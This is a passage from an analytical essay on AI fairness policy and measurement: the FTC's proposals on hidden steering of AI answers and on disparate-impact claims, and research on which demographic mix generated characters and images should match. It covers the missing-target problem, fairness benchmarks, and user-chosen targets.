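The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the Commission's worry about the states but opposes its remedy. In *R Street Comment on FTC Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer point to more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. They argue that developers cannot build fifty versions of one model, so the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. They want Congress to solve this and reject "algorithmic speech policing" by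 a federal agency.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) denies that there is any conflict. It argues that obeying a state law is not deceptive, that breaking one is more likely to be, and that only Congress can override the states. The first of these claims is too simple, because a company could obey Colorado's law and still lie to its customers about how it did so, but that lie would be the company's choice. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the Commission as objecting to a state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers". If a company can comply with Colorado's law and tell customers what it has done, the law does not require deception, and step 8 does not apply to it.

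The Commission could fall back on a looser test, under which federal law also overrides state laws that obstruct its purpose. The Commission would have to show that Colorado's law makes honest disclosure impractical. The ACLU notes that courts do this analysis themselves, law by law, and do not defer to an agency's conclusion.

The best case for the proposal is that customers cannot protect themselves. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that people now rely on AI systems for legal, financial and medical information, and concludes that the systems' integrity is a matter of consumer protection. The Commission cites a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking. Someone who does not know that a developer has altered an answer has no reason to look for another source.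 A duty to disclose deals with this with fewer drawbacks than a ban, as long as the Commission applies it equally to all hidden aims, whether or not it likes them.

On 31 August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC document as a proposal. A statement of this kind creates no new legal duties. Courts would probably test its theory only if the FTC sued a company over undisclosed steering or if someone used the theory to challenge a state law.

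### Unequal results without unequal treatment

In August 2026, the Commission also gave up disparate-impact claims, which challenge rules that apply to everyone but disadvantage one group more than another. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma and test scores that kept many Black workers out of better jobs. The company had not shown that these requirements measured the ability to do those jobs.

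In employment law, a worker who shows unequal results must also identify a practice that causes them. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The step from inequality to verdict therefore depends on the norm that employers ought not to keep unnecessary barriers that hold back one group more than others.

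The FTC announcement leaves this norm out. It describes disparate impact as the theory that a difference in outcomes "must be the result of unlawful discrimination", which would mean inferring discrimination from unequal outcomes alone. The full document, *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, acknowledges that businesses can usually argue necessity as a defense but says that this often gives them little protection.

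The Commission gives legal reasons for the change, chiefly that Congress never authorised it to bring such claims. It also argues that racial gaps can have innocent causes and that almost any policy affects some groups differently. Both points are true, but they don't refute the norm against needless barriers, which applies whoever caused the gap. The Commission's stronger argument is that companies afraid of being sued will balance their results by race, and so discriminate against individuals. This argument combines a prediction about companies, which evidence could test, with the norm that people should be treated as individuals.

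Stevens used the same norm in *Manhart* to reject the use of an accurate average. Anyone who accepts the norm as a reason not to balance results by race must also accept it when an employer wants to charge or refuse somebody because of a true statistic about their group. The Commission keeps part of the norm, since it will still sue lenders who intentionally treat people differently because of race or sex.

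The August statement also differs from the July draft on the power of the states. In a footnote, the Commission says that its renunciation does not override federal, state or local laws, but that complying with them will not necessarily protect a company from federal action. The Commission has loosened the terms of three earlier settlements with car dealers and a person who had worked for one.

Other people can still bring disparate impact claims. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) points out that these claims are written into Title VII and other statutes, which neither a president nor an agency can repeal. The Justice Department argued in June 2026 that the Constitution bars the federal government from coercing employers into decisions motivated by race, which could become an argument against Title VII's disparate impact provisions. A federal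 court in California has allowed disparate impact claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, in a suit by a man rejected for more than a hundred jobs.

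## Choosing whom generated text and images should show

A hiring tool assesses real applicants, and an employer can later find out whether its estimates were right. A language model that writes a story about "a CEO" invents the person, so it can't get the CEO's sex or race wrong. Men or white people can be overrepresented only across many stories, and a critic who claims they are needs a target distribution, the mix of groups that the outputs ought to match.

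The question arose before chatbots, with word embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words according to which other words appear near them, so words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. In 2017 the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured how much closer the numbers for each occupation were to those for female words than to those for male words. This measure had a correlation of about 0.9 with the share of its US workers who were women, so the associations described the workforce quite accurately. A researcher could reasonably use them to estimate how many nurses are women, but an employer who used them to rank applicants for a nursing job would penalise men for their sex.

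The characters that language models invent match the labour market less well. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), four models invented more than a million workers in 41 US occupations. The models tended to give nearly everyone in an occupation the same sex, and they made almost every housekeeper Hispanic. Compared with official statistics, the invented workers were on average more often Hispanic (by 17 percentage points) and Asian (by 12), and less often white (by 31) and Black (by 9). Part of the white shortfall arises because the official figures can count one person in several categories, which the models rarely did.

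If 70% of the people in an occupation are women, the most accurate way to guess each worker's sex is to guess "woman" every time, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing "woman" for a random 70% of the workers and "man" for the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But showing a woman every time would portray the occupation poorly, because it would leave out every man.

In February 2024, Google's image generator Gemini made a different kind of mistake when it produced black Vikings and Asian Nazis that nobody had asked for. Google then suspended the service (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *FACT-OR-FAIR*). Showing varied people is a defensible norm for a picture of a doctor, but a request for a Nazi soldier usually calls for a historical likeness, which can be factually wrong.

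### The missing target

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six language models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create a CEO in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of these CEOs were women. Exaggerating the existing majority cannot explain these shares, because only 33.0% of actual US chief executives are women. The shares also exceed women's 49.8% share of US residents and the 50% that an equal split between the sexes would give.

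The models showed too many women by any of these three figures. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a model that made each CEO a woman with 50% probability would produce 23 or more women out of 30 only about once in 400 attempts. The choice of target would matter more for a model that made 42% of its CEOs women, which is too many compared with actual CEOs and too few compared with residents.

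Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. The outputs don't show which distribution ought to be the standard, and neither do the population statistics or the formula for measuring distance. Anyone who wants a target has to make four decisions:

| Decision | Zheng and colleagues' answer | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is being judged, and for what use? | How often each group appears among invented characters in the present-day world | How well the characters simulate a workforce |
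| Whose representation counts? | Residents of the country in the prompt | People who hold the job, or the story's audience |
| How should the characters be divided? | Equal weight for each person | Equal weight for each group |
| Which data measure this? | Population estimates | Figures for adults only |

The third decision makes little difference for sex but a lot for race. The US census figures in the test have eight racial and ethnic categories. If each category got an equal share of the characters, 12.5% would be Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders, who are 0.19% of the population. A group's share would also grow if officials split it into two categories. Giving each person equal weight avoids both results, because each group's target is then its share of the population.

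Zheng and colleagues applied their target to 51,840 stories and character sketches from the six models, covering 12 countries and six jobs. Half of the prompts required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any answers. For these prompts, the models' average distance from the resident population across race, religion and orientation was between 0.51 and 0.61, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no group in common. Chance alone would have produced about 0.03.

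The largest distances were for sexual orientation. Claude Sonnet 5's distance was 0.93, which means that, on average, at most about 7% of its characters were straight, compared with more than 94% of people in the surveys. Requiring the models to state an orientation may have caused much of this gap, since they rarely mentioned one otherwise.

Changing the target from the residents to equal shares for each category moved the distance for a given country, job and attribute up or down by about 0.3 on average. In the ranking of the models, only Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max, the two furthest from the target, swapped places. The choice of target therefore matters less for choosing between these models than for judging how one model portrays a particular job.

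Zheng and colleagues say that inferring unfairness from a large distance requires two bridge premises. The first is that a model's mix of characters is unfair to the extent that it differs from the best-justified target, the one that would remain after someone had examined every alternative. The second is that the measured distance approximates that difference well enough. They don't claim to have established the second premise, because they considered only two populations and two ways of dividing the characters. They therefore avoid the is-ought fallacy by reporting distances without judging whether a model is fair.

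The first premise is also doubtful, because matching the target is at most one part of portraying people fairly. A model could write about equal numbers of male and female CEOs but describe the women's clothes and the men's decisions. It could also match the population's proportions of each race and each sex while making every Black CEO a man.

### Residents or job-holders

The most debatable of the four decisions is to count residents instead of people who hold the job. Zheng and colleagues argue that the share of women among chief executives results from education, promotion, discrimination and other influences, and that the statistic can't show which of these ought to shape fiction. A story can also describe a CEO's work accurately without reproducing the sex ratio of actual CEOs. Because the prompt names the United States, they think it matters whether the country's residents are included.

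Past injustice cannot be the whole reason for preferring residents, because it has shaped populations as well as professions. The racial mix of the United States, for example, reflects slavery and immigration law. Zheng and colleagues accept this and base their preference on the premise that the place in the prompt, rather than the job, determines whose representation counts. They adopt this premise openly and allow that others may reject it.

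The premise causes problems for some jobs. Zheng and colleagues' rule sets the same target for every job in a country, so only about 1.7% of the rabbis in stories about the United States would be Jewish. They allow defensible exceptions, and this one is easy to defend because a rabbi must be Jewish. An amended norm could let a job limit the characters when it has such a requirement, but not when one group merely happens to hold most of the posts, as with men and CEOs. The problem doesn't arise for the six jobs in the test (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner).

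The norm also depends on what the user wants. An economist simulating a workforce needs the actual 33%, and so might a novelist writing about a woman in a boardroom full of men. Zheng and colleagues agree that job-holders are the right population for a simulation or a historical reconstruction. But we can't tell from a prompt like "create a CEO in the United States" which kind of user wrote it.

People can also defend either target by its effects. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it, which favours showing more women than the profession has. But readers who mostly meet female CEOs in fiction may come to believe that women already hold half of the top jobs, and see less reason to ask why they don't. Researchers could test both predictions, and the results may differ between a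 children's book and a business school case study.

It is unclear whether characters should reflect the residents of the country named in the prompt. A story in Chinese about an American engineer probably has Chinese-speaking readers, who might be the relevant public instead. In a preliminary test of one model, Zheng and colleagues found that 68% of its characters were women when the prompts were in English and 43% when the same prompts were in Chinese. Reflecting the named country's residents is a sensible default for a casual request for a story set in the present, but the case for it is much weaker once anything is known about the purpose or the audience.

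### Questions of fact and questions about individuals

The Gemini images led many people to think that a model must choose between accuracy and diversity. Huang and colleagues built a test of this from 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy. They ask models objective queries about which sex or race has the highest or lowest rate. Their subjective queries describe a situation, such as a supermarket guard deciding which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. The query gives only each person's name, age, sex and race.

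The two kinds of query have different standards. The factuality score is the share of answers that are correct. The fairness score rests on the norm that nobody should apply group statistics indiscriminately to individuals, so Huang and colleagues want the model to choose at random. The fairness score's main component is entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. The entropy score is 1 if a model gives each of the *k* possible answers equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one.

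They prove that the factuality score limits the entropy score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability *a*. Its answers are most evenly spread if it divides the remaining 1 − *a* equally among the *k* − 1 wrong answers, so the highest possible entropy score is

[−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

For a question with two options and 90% accuracy, using base-2 logarithms, this is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47. It is 0 at 100% accuracy and 1 at 50%, the accuracy of guessing by coin toss.

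The proof is sound, but it compares the accuracy and the variety of the same answers to the same question. If a question has one right answer, a model can vary its answers only by sometimes being wrong, so variety is undesirable there. A model that can distinguish objective from subjective queries can answer every factual question correctly and still spread its choices evenly when it has to pick a suspect. Most of the language models that Huang and colleagues tested came close to doing both on queries about sex. GPT-4o, for example, answered 96% of the objective queries correctly and had a fairness score of 0.98 on the subjective ones.

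The models did much worse on facts about race, where GPT-4o had the best result with 55%. A trade-off between accuracy and variety doesn't explain these errors, because GPT-4o's entropy score on the same queries was only 0.04, so it was repeating wrong answers.

The trade-off is real when a model can't tell which kind of query it has received. "Show me a nurse" might come from someone illustrating a report on the labour market or from someone designing a recruitment poster, and the same mix of nurses can't be best for both. Asking what the picture is for would help more than any compromise between the two scores.

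Choosing at random is also an odd ideal for the guard. If one of the four people is guilty, a guard who picks at random will pick an innocent person three times out of four. The sensible answer is that race and sex are not enough information to identify a suspect, but the test requires a choice.

When Huang and colleagues added the relevant statistic to the prompt, the language models picked someone from the race with the highest rate in 44% to 53% of cases instead of 25%. Huang and colleagues classify this as representativeness bias, a cognitive error. But if the question is who is most likely to have done something, and the model has almost no other information, using the statistic is consistent with Bayes' rule. The better objection is to how the guard would use the answer.

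Another component of the fairness score compares a model's answers about the highest rate with its answers about the lowest. A model that answers "male" to both gets a perfect score, because it does not associate either sex with good or bad outcomes. Huang and colleagues accept this result. By that standard, an image generator that never showed a woman would be perfectly fair, although it would be far from any of the targets Zheng and colleagues consider.

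The factuality score is even harder to interpret for images. Huang and colleagues asked four image generators for portraits of a person "representing" the highest or lowest rate of something, and marked a portrait as wrong if it showed a different group from the one with that rate in the statistics. The generators scored between 36% and 44%, close to chance. But a portrait of one person can't show which group has the lowest unemployment rate, so a low score is weak evidence that a generator misrepresents the world.

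### Recognising real differences

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of the 37 language-model fairness benchmarks they reviewed count as bias any difference in how a model treats groups. Yet some differences are real, and the law requires or allows others. The US military draft applies only to men, for example, and American law lets a synagogue restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews.

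Wang and colleagues sort benchmarks into three kinds. A descriptive benchmark might test whether a model knows which groups are overrepresented in a job, and a normative one might test whether it can tell which of two assumptions about a person would be more harmful. Correlation benchmarks test for associations, for instance by having a model complete the sentence "The woman worked as". They don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, so they too lack a target.

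The researchers wrote 16,000 questions, half descriptive and half normative, and tried them on ten models from 2024. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They calculated two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly.
- Contextual awareness takes those correct answers and divides them by their number plus the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second half.

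Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 cases and wrongly does so in 200 of another 1,000. Its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 75%. Neither score is much use alone. A model that always picked the right group in the first 1,000 cases, but picked a group every time in the second 1,000, would score 100% on difference awareness and 50% on contextual awareness.

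GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on well-known fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training models to behave well is part of the cause.

Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse, even on questions of fact. A model might correctly answer that women are overrepresented in an occupation but, when instructed to be fair, answer that neither sex is. Whatever happens inside the model, a moral instruction has changed its answer to a factual question, as in the moralistic fallacy. The instructions call for "unbiased" answers without specifying which of the word's two senses applies.

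The normative questions are harder to score. One is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, white management analysts, or neither. The benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct where they are underrepresented. But someone can accept that fact and still oppose affirmative action, so a model's answer of "neither" may reflect either a factual error or a different norm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest the values in these questions and advise against averaging scores across benchmarks.

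Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that the low scores arise because models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as an easier substitute for the full question. To test this, they split each normative question into two stages. The model first decides whether group membership should matter in the situation, then answers the question in light of that decision. They compared this method with four other ways of prompting on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. The two-stage method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

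Some of this gain may come from a new shortcut. Group membership should matter in half of the questions, but in the first stage Llama-3-8B labelled it as relevant in about 99% or more of them on every benchmark. A model that nearly always labels group membership as relevant will catch most of the questions where it is, which raises its difference awareness without showing better judgment. GPT-5.6-Luna's labels varied by topic, marking group membership as relevant in 97% of the questions about affirmative action but only 11% of those about cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the shortcut has moved from the second stage to the first.

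They also replaced the models' first-stage decisions with the correct ones, and then with the opposite ones. If the second stage relied on the first, the correct decisions should have produced much better answers. The answers were much better on two of the four benchmarks but hardly changed on the other two.

Evidence from inside the models fits the explanation better. In six of the seven models the researchers could examine, the internal activity associated with equal treatment was stronger in more than 70% of the scenarios than the activity associated with recognising differences. This suggests that equal treatment is the default. But Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive questions, so their results can't show whether this default makes models get facts wrong.

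### Letting users state the target

If the right target depends on the purpose, the user is often the best person to choose it. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that lets users choose the target for images. A user who wants pictures of doctors can ask for equal shares of each group, the actual shares in a particular country, or any other mix. A language model looks up statistics where they exist and records its sources and its confidence in them. The system then divides the request into more specific ones, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and generates the right number of images for each.

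Without the system, an image generator based on Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to fewer than 2% of people in high-status jobs but almost half of those in low-status jobs. When Nizam and Davis used the system to request equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, the figure for high-status jobs rose to 30%. They measured error by subtracting each group's target share from its actual share, squaring the differences and adding them up. Across all 30 jobs tested, the average error fell from 0.129 (roughly that of a 60%, 30% and 10% mix) to 0.030. It also fell with three other image generators, though all four were older models.

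Two of the other methods they tested overshot badly. With one of them, EntiGen, 78% of the people in high-status jobs had dark skin, although the target was a third. Nizam and Davis explain that image generators respond much more strongly to requests for dark skin than to requests for light skin, probably because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often. A developer who adds diversity to prompts without measuring the results may therefore miss the target by a wide margin.

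The system still needs a default for cases where the user has no target in mind and no suitable statistics exist. Nizam and Davis chose equal shares of six skin tones. They apply this even to "a person suspected of a crime", for which the unaltered generator mostly showed darker skin. They reject arrest statistics as a target because the figures reflect policing and other social conditions. If policing were the only problem, better crime data would make a suitable target. Anyone who would still want equal shares needs a different reason, such as that pictures of suspects should not influence whom people fear.

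Stating the target lets people check a system against it, but doesn't make the target a good one. Nizam and Davis call every target normative and warn that someone could use their system to exclude a group altogether. A company that sells such a system would have to decide whether to allow that.

In a single answer, a model can sometimes avoid choosing whom to show by offering several versions. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not specify the doctor's sex, and Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for such sentences. Wang and colleagues recommend offering several options when a request leaves the choice open, as requests for stories often do. This works less well for long stories, because few people want to read two versions.

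Most people who ask for a story about a CEO will probably never set a target, so developers' defaults will still determine what most of them see. A developer could publish those defaults, say what each is meant to achieve and measure how closely the outputs match. Users who wanted CEOs to be women at the actual rate, or half the time, would then know whether they needed to ask for it. This disclosure would also answer the FTC's complaint about hidden steering.
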